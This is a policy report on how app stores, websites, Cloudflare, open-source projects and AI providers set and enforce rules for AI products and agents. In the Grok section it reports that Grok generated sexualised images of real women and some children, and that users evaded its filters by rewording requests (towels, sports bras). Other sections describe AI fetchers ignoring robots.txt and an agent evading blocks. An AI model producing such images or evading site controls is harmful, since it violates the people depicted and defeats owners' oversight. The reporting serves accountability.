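These studies all examine apps that had already passed review, or GPTs that may never have been reviewed. Because none of them compares the same products before and after review, a high rate of violations doesn't show that review has no effect.

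Suppose a store bans apps that can digitally undress people, and developers submit 1,000 photo apps, 800 of which can do this. If reviewers reject 600 of those 800 and accept the 200 harmless apps, the store lists 400 apps, half of which break the rule. Without review, 80% would break it. A researcher who tests the listed apps will report the 50% but won't see the 600 rejected apps, or any that developers didn't submit because of the rule.

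Apple and Google could measure this by testing a random sample of rejected apps alongside the versions they later approved. Outside researchers could submit test apps with known faults, but Apple threatens to expel anyone who tries to trick its reviewers. They would need a safe harbour like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed for testing models.

The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison covers two apps, DreamFace and RemakeFace. Both produced nude images in January, but when the Tech Transparency Project tested them again for its April report, they produced only images of women in bikinis. Either app could have changed because of the January report, a warning from Google or fear of prosecution. The comparison also leaves out the apps that Google had removed, so it can't show how a typical developer responds.

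### The demands to remove X and Grok

The most complete public record of a store's negotiations with an AI developer is about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and is part of the social network X. In January 2026, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear.

Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both apps. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, argues that ignoring X would undermine the companies' claim in court that their stores were safer than letting people download apps directly. Women's groups made the same demand, but neither company removed either app.

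Apple was pressuring xAI in private, however. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) dates Apple's warning to January, but the public learned of it only in April, when NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to the senators. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes the letter. Apple had found both X and Grok in violation and asked for a plan to improve their moderation. It rejected a first update because the changes didn't go far enough. It accepted the next version of X but rejected Grok, and warned that it might remove Grok from the store. It approved a later version of Grok after further changes.

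Over the same period, X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of people to put them in revealing clothes. The changes had some effect, and by April Grok was producing far fewer sexualised images than in January, according to NBC News, though reporters still documented dozens of cases in a month. Some users got round the restrictions by asking Grok to show people in towels or sports bras. The Grok app refused when the Tech Transparency Project asked it to undress women, perhaps because the project asked more directly than those users did.

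It is much harder to say how much of this was due to Apple. Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations in January, and Indonesia blocked Grok. Any of these, or the bad publicity, could have persuaded xAI to act. The best evidence that Apple had a separate effect is that, according to its letter, xAI made further changes after Apple rejected its update. But xAI might have made those changes anyway, and Apple was writing to senators who had accused it of doing nothing, so it had good reason to emphasise its role.

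Dated copies of each rejected version would help show whether Apple or the regulators led xAI to restrict the Grok app, as would a comparison with Grok's website, which Apple doesn't review. Apple's pressure would be the more likely cause if xAI restricted the app weeks before the website, but the regulators would be at least as plausible a cause if it restricted both on the same day. Neither Apple nor xAI seems to have published such a record, and Google has said little about its own dealings with xAI.

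Apple's pressure also applied only to the apps its reviewers examined. In April the Tech Transparency Project tested Uncensored AI, a small Japanese developer's App Store app that used xAI's Grok model to edit pictures. The app complied when asked to show a clothed woman topless. The developer said he had "no idea" that Grok could produce such images, and tightened the app's moderation settings. A store has to find this fault separately in every app built on the model, whereas xAI could correct it for all of them at once.

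## Rules for how AI agents, websites and open-source projects deal with one another

Website owners and open-source projects rely on interaction norms, which are shared rules, often without legal force, for how agents, websites and projects deal with one another. Website owners lack the leverage of app store operators, who can insist on inspecting apps because developers need their stores. Anyone can write a program that requests a public web page without signing an agreement.

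A norm usually starts as a request that visitors are free to ignore. It gains some force when a standards body publishes a common format, because any program can then read the request. A large intermediary can apply the norm to millions of sites by default and turn visitors away. A company can also write the rule into a contract, as Meta did when it barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp, or ask a court to order a visitor to stop.

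### How robots.txt works

The oldest norm of this kind on the web is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists which automated visitors may read which pages. Sites have used it since 1994. An owner who wants to keep out GPTBot, the crawler that collects text for training OpenAI's models, can publish two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the second applies the ban to the whole site, because every page's path begins with a slash. A well-behaved crawler downloads this file first and leaves the site if the file bans it by name.

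All of this happens in the crawler's code. The site's server doesn't check later requests against the file, so if GPTBot requested the home page anyway, the server would send it. A crawler can also skip the file or use a different name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the format in 2022. This settled details such as which rule applies when two conflict, but under the standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

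AI companies gave many website owners a reason to write such rules. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked restrictions on the sites behind C4, a large collection of web text that many developers have used for training. In the year to 2024, new robots.txt rules closed off about 5% of the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot by July 2025.

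Many sites shut out AI crawlers by banning all bots. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 27.2% of the sites it examined did this, while another 12.7% banned AI crawlers by name. Only 1.8% expressly welcomed AI crawlers. Zyte sells web scraping, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the public robots.txt files.

### Which visitors obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran controlled experiments with robots.txt at Duke University and observed 130 self-identified bots over 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules. This makes commercial sense, because a crawler can slow down on request and still get the text, but it gets nothing if it obeys a complete ban. Some kinds of bot, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file. The experiments covered only one university's sites,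 and bots may behave differently on a newspaper's.

The most widely quoted compliance figures come from TollBit, which charges AI bots for access to publishers' sites and so benefits from reports that robots.txt doesn't work. The 2025 figures are from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) and Digiday, and the 2026 figure from PPC Land (2026).

| Period | What TollBit measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
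| April–June 2025 | Share of all AI bots' requests that went against robots.txt | 13.26% |
| October–December 2025 | Share of all AI bots' scrapes that went against robots.txt | 30% |
| January–June 2026 | Share of identified AI page fetchers that reached forbidden pages on European sites | About 15% |

The last figure counts fetchers rather than requests and covers only Europe, so it doesn't show that compliance improved in 2026. The rise during 2025 is also ambiguous, because the share of requests that break a rule can grow simply because site owners forbid more pages. Suppose a crawler ignores robots.txt and requests the same 1,000 pages every month. If site owners forbid 100 of those pages, 10% of its requests break a rule. If they later forbid 300, 30% do, although the crawler hasn't changed. To measure compliance, TollBit would also need to know how many requests bots would have made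 without the rules.

Page fetchers load a single page as soon as someone asks a chatbot a question. Three of them, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned them by name. PPC Land points out that a newer fetcher may have a low count of violations only because it is little known and few sites have written rules against it. Only 9% of European sites ban Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

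Some of these visits follow the companies' stated policies. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person has asked for the page. Perplexity says the same about its own fetcher, and Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect it.

OpenAI's position has some logic, since people with ordinary browsers have never had to consult robots.txt. But a person who visits a newspaper's page sees its advertisements, while a chatbot's user may read only a summary. OpenAI does honour bans on its search crawler, so a site that bans it disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, but ChatGPT-User may still visit. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

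### Cloudflare's default blocks

Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites and speeds up their delivery, can block visitors that a website has asked to stay away. More than 20% of web domains use its network. When someone requests a page from one of these domains, the request reaches Cloudflare's computers first, and Cloudflare can refuse it before the site's own server receives it.

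In July 2024 Cloudflare gave its customers a button to block all AI crawlers, and more than a million used it. On 1 July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default, though site owners can choose to let them in. It also began a private trial of "pay-per-crawl", which lets publishers charge for each bot visit, according to ITPro. Stephanie Cohen, its chief strategy officer, told The National (2025) that the change would create the conditions for a new business model for the internet.

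Cloudflare's new default blocks the AI crawlers it recognises, whereas site owners previously had to block them themselves. This probably matters most for small sites, whose owners have little time to study bots.

There is little evidence of what the blocks achieved. Cloudflare reported that traffic from Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had fallen by 71% since the first week of July 2024. The blocks may have deterred ByteDance, but it may also have needed less text or sent crawlers under another name. Cloudflare could learn more by comparing sites that joined just before blocking became the default in 2025 with those that joined just after, though this would not show whether any model was trained on less text.

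In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a more detailed scheme. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker divide AI visitors into three main types: search crawlers, which index pages; agents, which act for a user; and training crawlers, which collect text for training. From 15 September, Cloudflare would by default block agents and training crawlers from pages with advertisements on newly added sites, but still admit search crawlers. It would apply the strictest relevant rule to a crawler with several purposes. Cloudflare classed Googlebot as both a search and a training crawler, so Googlebot would lose access to any site whose owner had blocked training.

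Few website owners can do without appearing in Google search. On the day the new rules were due to take effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a way for sites to refuse AI training and stay in search results, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple honour such refusals, while support through robots.txt was still pending at Microsoft's Bing.

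Cloudflare's threat may have helped to win this agreement, but site owners must still trust Google not to train on their pages, because Googlebot continues to collect them for search. A smaller AI company doesn't get the same trust if Cloudflare blocks its crawler outright.

### Proving who sent an agent

A site can apply different rules to different visitors only if it can tell them apart. Sites usually do this by reading the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends with each page request to identify itself. The string can contain anything, so a dishonest crawler can identify itself as Chrome and a spammer can identify itself as GPTBot.

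Some companies publish the internet addresses their bots use, so that a site can check whether a request came from one of them. This works poorly for an agent in a user's browser, because its requests come from the user's address. The IETF has been developing another method, called Web Bot Auth. An agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor that copies the agent's name still can't produce the signature without the secret key.

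The signature identifies the operator but doesn't prove that the agent will behave well, or that the user wanted what it is doing. It also doesn't identify the operator's customers. If Wrenfield ran a shopping agent on Cloudflare's servers, a website might see only Cloudflare. Lee and Becker propose that intermediaries use the Forwarded header, an existing part of web requests, to name the company behind each request and state how that company will use the content. Like the safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends to routers, this depends on the intermediary's honesty.

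Cloudflare gives bots "Verified" status if their operators represent themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. An operator that loses this status could lose access to a large part of the web. But agents that identify themselves accurately are the easiest to block, so operators who expect a refusal have a reason to stay anonymous. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system may not work for people who can't safely be identifiable.

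### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a separate way to reach other companies' data and services. It is a shared format for connecting AI applications to them, and many of the connectors that chatbot companies review for their directories use it.

Suppose Wrenfield wants its character to send a subscriber's mother flowers. A florist who supports MCP runs a program, called a server, that gives Wrenfield's software a list of tools such as "search bouquets" and "place order", each with a description and the information it requires. The model reads the list and picks a tool. Wrenfield's software sends the request, and the florist's server carries it out and returns the result. The florist can require the subscriber to log in and approve the connection, which lets the agent use the account without receiving the password.

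The florist therefore decides what agents can do and can leave out anything risky. But MCP doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Its specification tells developers to get users' consent before an agent uses a tool, though it also says the protocol can't enforce this.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and controlled it until December 2025, when it transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic had set up this foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Maintainers decide on changes through public proposals. This makes it harder for Anthropic to change the protocol for its own benefit, though AI companies that depend on MCP still have strong influence over it.

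No shop has to run an MCP server. If the florist doesn't have one, Wrenfield's agent could still click through the shop's ordinary website as a person would. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity went to court over an agent that did this.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for the user, in 2025. The agent, called the Assistant, takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step.

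Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have revealed when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

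Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity's servers direct its agent, the Assistant, so Perplexity itself was entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. It also complained that the agent posed security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery. Perplexity replied that its servers never contact Amazon's and that the Assistant is software the customer uses, much like a browser that fills in an address at checkout. It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day (2026).

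On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, but the appeals court suspended the order before ruling on it. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a description of her decision as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the hacking law to AI agents.

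The appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the law punishes a person or company that gains entry to a computer without permission. The court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person", and said that on the evidence so far it was the user who entered Amazon's store with its help. In the court's view, Perplexity's screenshots and instructions didn't amount to entry. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because only one of the security risks Amazon cited from its expert involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon's. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

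The ruling leaves open whether an agent must identify itself. The court mentioned the missing user-agent string but decided the case on who had entered Amazon's computers. It also limited its decision to this agent and this evidence, and a company with more control over its agent might lose a similar case.

The ruling also does not oblige a site to admit every agent that a customer has authorised. Judge Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since taken this approach in an amended complaint against Perplexity, filed on 21 September, which relies more on contract law and accuses the company of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

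The previous evening Amazon had started blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had agreed to. Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords, and it refused to remove Amazon from the service.

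Amazon evidently recognised Muse without its cooperation, so a large company doesn't always need agents to identify themselves. But Amazon's staff spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, which few small shops could afford to do. Contract law also has limits. Amazon's customers clearly accepted its terms, but suing or expelling them would be bad for business. Amazon may find it harder to enforce the terms against an agent's maker, which may never have agreed to them.

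### AI-written contributions to open-source projects

Open-source projects have a similar problem with code contributions. Anyone can submit a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), and a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to review it. A coding agent can write a plausible pull request in minutes, while a careful review may take an hour. Maintainers call worthless AI-generated pull requests "AI slop".

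Many projects have responded with written policies. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found policies in 245 (about 12%). They added policies from 36 other well-known projects and organisations, then classified all 281 by hand.

| Rule | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
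| Forbids AI-written code | 14.9% | Zig, a programming language, bans AI-written code and prose |
| Permits or encourages AI-written code | 83.3% | The Scala 3 compiler accepts code written with AI tools |
| Requires close human involvement | 67.3% | Rust Analyzer wants a person who understands the work |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 48.8% | Deno rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use |
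| Forbids AI in discussions with maintainers | 27.8% | DuckDB may hide comments that seem AI-written |

These rules overlap. Many projects that accept AI-written code still require people to write their own comments. A maintainer who asks why a change works wants to know whether the contributor understands it, and an answer pasted from a chatbot doesn't show that.

Open-source projects have different rules for disclosing AI use, so a contributor who follows one project's rules could break another's. Some ask for a note in the pull request, others for a label on each saved change, and a few want both. The Linux kernel recently stopped requiring contributors to name the model, to avoid giving its maker free advertising. The Python library Requests accepts AI-assisted code but makes contributors remove labels that credit an AI tool as co-author. Some agents add these labels automatically.

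*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, compared with 83.3% in the later study. Much of this apparent decline in bans could come from a difference in method, because the later study also searched files that give instructions to coding agents, and projects that keep such files probably favor AI more than most.

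The policies are also new. Of 92 files devoted to AI rules, owners created eight in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and they have revised about half. Hora and colleagues counted 188 penalties and precautions against slop. Nearly half were threats to close poor pull requests with little or no review, and about a fifth were threats to ban the contributor. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, publishes a list of offenders that other projects can use. PocketBase, a database tool, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders.

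A project that requires contributors to disclose AI use relies on their honesty, just as a site that bans GPTBot relies on the honesty of crawler operators. A maintainer can see that code is bad but usually can't prove that a model wrote it. If reviewers treat disclosed AI work more harshly, contributors will learn to stop disclosing it, and the drop in disclosures might be mistaken for a drop in AI use. A requirement that contributors explain and test their code is easier to enforce, because a maintainer can ask them about the code regardless of who or what wrote it.

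No published study seems to have measured whether any of these policies reduces the number of poor contributions or improves the rest. Simply comparing a project before and after it adopted a policy would be misleading, because maintainers tend to write rules when slop is at its worst, and it might have declined anyway. Researchers could instead compare projects that adopted a policy with similar projects that had as much slop but no policy, measuring the hours spent on review and the share of accepted changes that later needed fixing.

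## Rules that also protect the operator's business

Many platform operators compete with the developers they govern, so they gain more from their rules than volunteers who ban AI-written code from a project, who gain little except time. In their dispute over shopping agents, Perplexity accused Amazon of using its rules to protect its own business.

An operator's motives are hard to observe, and one rule can protect both the public and the company's income. Outsiders can still test whether a rule fits the reason given for it. They can check whether the operator accepts a similar limit on its own products, and whether the rule covers the conduct that causes the stated risk and little else. They can also check whether a narrower rule would have been clearly less effective, and whether a developer can appeal a refusal to anyone but the operator. A rule may fail one of these tests for an innocent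 reason. An operator might exempt its own product, for example, because it can monitor that product closely. If a rule fails most of them, the stated risk probably isn't the main reason for it.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. This can be cheap. At $10 per million tokens (pieces of words), 500,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $5,000.

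OpenAI forbids customers to use its models or their outputs to help train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers writing training data, scoring another model's answers and choosing which data to keep, even if somebody else does the training. OpenAI's stated reason is that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, "can transfer capabilities" without transferring OpenAI's safeguards. This is plausible, because a model trained on good answers about chemistry learns some chemistry but doesn't get the filters on OpenAI's computers, and it may not learn to refuse dangerous requests unless its training data includes refusals.

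The ban fits this reason poorly, though, because it depends on whether the new model replaces something OpenAI sells, not on how dangerous the model is. The ban would cover a rival chatbot with better safeguards than OpenAI's but might not cover a specialised model with no safeguards. Wrenfield would also break the rule if it trained a small model on 50,000 of its character's replies to replace OpenAI's. That model would add little danger, but it would let Wrenfield stop paying OpenAI.

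An older version of OpenAI's business terms let customers use outputs to fine-tune (train further) the models in OpenAI's own service. This exception serves both safety and business, since OpenAI can still monitor such a model and the customer keeps paying for it. A narrower rule might allow distillation if the developer tested the new model's safeguards before release. OpenAI could reply that it has no control over a model on someone else's computer. That is a fair reason to restrict the distillation of any capable model, but it doesn't explain why the ban covers only models that could replace OpenAI's.

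Anthropic's usage policy fits the safety argument better in this respect, because it forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation, whether or not the model competes with Claude. But Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, also forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", and this clause has no safety condition. Anthropic's *K12 Terms* for schools contain the same clause. As Anthropic adds products, a customer can become a competitor without changing anything. Wrenfield might already be a competitor, because people can also chat with Claude in the evening.

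Customers can appeal to OpenAI if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly. Under the company's May 2025 services agreement, a business that still disagreed had to try to settle informally, for up to 60 days, and then accept binding arbitration. An arbitrator is independent, but a small firm that has lost access to its model may not survive long enough to get a ruling. The agreement also let OpenAI claim lost profits from a customer who broke its restrictions, although it ruled out such claims in most other disputes.

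Providers' current terms contain no general ban on research on open models, despite complaints in June 2026 that their terms barred it. OpenAI expressly allows research, evaluation and benchmarking, and none of the universal standards in Anthropic's usage policy forbids studying an open model. But these versions took effect in November, so they don't establish what researchers were allowed to do in June.

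The complaints are stronger for one common method. Researchers often use a strong commercial model to grade an open model's answers, then train the open model on the grades. OpenAI forbids this if the open model is meant as a substitute for its own models, and the ban also covers evaluation results that someone later uses for training. Under Anthropic's policy, researchers would need authorisation to train on Claude's grades. A researcher can therefore publish a comparison of two models but may not be allowed to use it to improve the weaker one.

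### Limits on regions and owners

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions where it doesn't sell, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives both security and commercial reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and their foreign subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications for the military. The subsidiaries could also distil Claude into their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

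According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's broader wording of November 2026 also counts individual owners and control without a majority stake, and the company described it as a clarification.

Anthropic loses sales by restricting access based on ownership, which makes its security reasons more believable, although keeping Claude from future rivals might be worth more than those sales. Ownership is also a rough guide to the risk, since the rule blocks a recipe app in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner but may miss someone who works secretly for a foreign army and registers a company in a friend's name.

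Anthropic could instead admit small firms after an identity check and limit how much they use Claude, which would make large-scale distillation harder. These measures would do less to prevent military use, because Anthropic can't see what happens to a program after Claude has helped to write it. The 2025 announcement made no exception for a majority-owned company that could show it was independent of its owner.

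### Rival coding tools and borrowed subscriptions

Anthropic has also restricted access for commercial reasons, without claiming that the customer was dangerous. In June 2025 it sharply cut access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that computing power was scarce. Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

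Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

A dispute over subscriptions affected ordinary users more directly. A Claude subscription covers Anthropic's own Claude Code for a flat monthly price. Some subscribers also used their login to run outside agents such as OpenClaw, which can work all night. If a $20 subscription covered work that would cost $150 at the metered price, the subscriber saved $130. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* dates a restriction on this practice to February 2026. Anthropic urged these users to switch to API keys and pay by use. Its current usage policy also forbids services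 that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which software is sending them.

This rule fails the test of equal treatment, because Claude Code users keep the flat price while users of rival tools pay by the request. A cap on each subscriber's total use would limit the cost whichever tool they chose, and Anthropic already sets such caps. The ban on misrepresentation is easier to defend, because misuse is harder to investigate when a provider can't tell which software is sending requests.

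OpenAI may also have a commercial motive for requiring approval for routers and gateways. A router lets a developer compare prices and switch to another company's model by changing a line of code, which weakens the lock-in that benefits OpenAI. By refusing approval, OpenAI could push customers to buy from it directly. Still, the rule fits OpenAI's stated risk fairly well, because routers do hide individual users. OpenAI could help outsiders judge its motives by publishing its refusals and the reasons for them. If it refused routers that had good safeguards but mostly sold rivals' models, the commercial explanation would look much stronger.

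### WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose chatbots

Competition authorities have examined one such rule in detail. Meta owns WhatsApp and offers an assistant, Meta AI, on it. Businesses can connect their systems to WhatsApp through an API, and AI companies used this API to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. These assistants included ChatGPT, the Spanish assistant Luzia, and Poke, from The Interaction Company of California.

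In October 2025 Meta banned AI providers from using the API if AI was the main thing they offered through it. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. The clause, quoted in a decision by Italy's competition authority (AGCM, 2025), twice leaves the judgement to Meta "in its sole discretion".

The proceedings moved quickly for a competition case. The dates below come from AGCM, the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* and Armellini's *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (2026).

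| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | AGCM opens a case about Meta AI's prominent place in WhatsApp |
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bans new general-purpose chatbots at once, and existing ones from 15 January 2026 |
| 4 December 2025 | The European Commission opens its own case, covering the European Economic Area except Italy |
| 24 December 2025 | AGCM announces an order to suspend the ban in Italy |
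| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rival chatbots for a fee |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission announces that it intends to order Meta to restore access |
| 8 June 2026 | AGCM announces that it has closed its case, because the Commission's now covers Italy |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days |

Meta justified the ban by citing the load on its computers, not safety. A spokesperson said that chatbots "put a strain on our systems", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). But the strain depends on the number and size of messages, not on whether AI is a company's main product. Under the clause, an airline could send a million AI-written messages a day while an AI start-up with 1,000 users lost access. Meta AI stayed on WhatsApp, though Meta may run it on systems built for it.

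Rivals had also suggested milder solutions. OpenAI offered money and staff to help run the infrastructure, and Luzia's maker asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message. AGCM found that these proposals produced no results. The ban therefore did badly on all four tests.

The fee that replaced the ban fits Meta's reason better, because a company that sends more messages pays more. Meta also argued that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, replied that competitors could not sustain so high a fee, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). If the fee were five cents a reply, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the developer about $30 a month, more than many subscriptions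 bring in.

The Commission's June order is temporary. The Commission found only that Meta had "at first sight" abused a dominant position, and that waiting for a final decision risked serious and irreparable harm to competition. It has issued such an order only once before under its current rules, against the chip company Broadcom. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

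The outcome may depend on how much rivals need WhatsApp. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that a dominant company can generally refuse competitors access to something unless they can't do without it. Authorities can establish abuse more easily when the company has already given competitors access and then withdraws it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* makes a stronger case against Meta, based on the EU court's *Android Auto* judgment. That case concerned Google's refusal to admit a charging app to its car software. The court held that a dominant company may have to admit competitors to a platform it built for others to use, even if they could manage without it. It accepted security and technical impossibility as possible justifications, so an operator with a real safety reason can still defend a refusal.

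Meta's argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp is most convincing for ChatGPT, which was already the most widely used chatbot and has its own app. Luzia has also had its own app, since January 2024. Poke depends more on access to WhatsApp because it works inside messaging apps, although it is also available through iMessage and text messages.

The Commission published its full decision in October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about technical pressure, the need for access and the replacement fee. The order lasts up to three years while the main investigation continues. Meta said in June that it would appeal, but no ruling on an appeal seems to have been published. In 2001 the EU's General Court suspended an earlier interim order, against the data company IMS Health, within months, and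 the Commission later withdrew it.

Competition law would be harder to use against the other rules discussed here. The EU ban on abusing a dominant position applies only to dominant companies, and customers can choose among several model providers. A provider that isn't dominant can usually refuse to sell to a rival, even without a safety reason.

### What excluded developers did

In theory, rules that keep rivals from learning can influence which models succeed. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-period mathematical model of this. In the first period, an established provider decides how open to make its AI model, and a developer adapts that model for a product. In the second, a rival provider arrives. The more open the first provider was, the more easily the developer can adapt the rival's model. But the developer's experience with the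 first provider's model also makes it cheaper to stay with that provider.

If both providers are equally open in the second period, the developer's costs of reaching quality Q are proportional to:

cost of staying = Q² ÷ (1 + kα)

cost of switching = Q² ÷ (1 + η)

Here η is the first provider's earlier openness, α is how much people used the product, and k is how much that experience helps. If both providers charge the same, the developer stays when kα is larger than η.

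Suppose full openness means η = 1. If kα would be 1.5 at that level, the provider can be fully open and still keep the developer as a customer. If kα would be only 0.6, the developer would leave. Reducing openness to 0.3 also reduces use, because adapting the AI model becomes more expensive. If the developer considers only its first-period profit, kα falls to 0.39, which is still enough to keep it. If kα would be 0.1 at full openness, the provider would have to be almost completely closed to keep the developer. Xu and colleagues find that such a provider does better to be open, charge a high price and give up the later market. Providers with a moderate advantage therefore have the most reason to hold back rivals.

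A ban on distillation resembles a cut in openness, because rivals can learn less from the model. But the calculation holds only if the restriction works, and real rivals may evade it or learn from someone else.

OpenAI had never officially sold its services in mainland China, but many developers there reached them indirectly. In July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from places it didn't support. Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu AI quickly offered free credit or help to developers who switched to their models. The cut-off was incomplete, because business customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure.

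The offers show that Chinese companies saw an opportunity, but they don't show how many developers accepted or whether their products improved. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) states that the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of Chinese models, but gives no measurement. Much of that growth had already begun. Alibaba released its first downloadable Qwen model in 2023, and DeepSeek set off a price war among Chinese providers in May 2024, two months before the block. American limits on chip exports gave Chinese companies another reason to develop efficient methods. The block may have helped local providers win customers, but no published study seems to have separated its effect from these other causes.

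An earlier interruption in Italy allows a better measurement, though only of the first few days. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there in spring 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose. Such a large drop is surprising only four months after ChatGPT's release, and something else may have contributed over so short a period. Still, the quick recovery suggests that many developers found a way round the block, which would make a lasting slowdown less likely.

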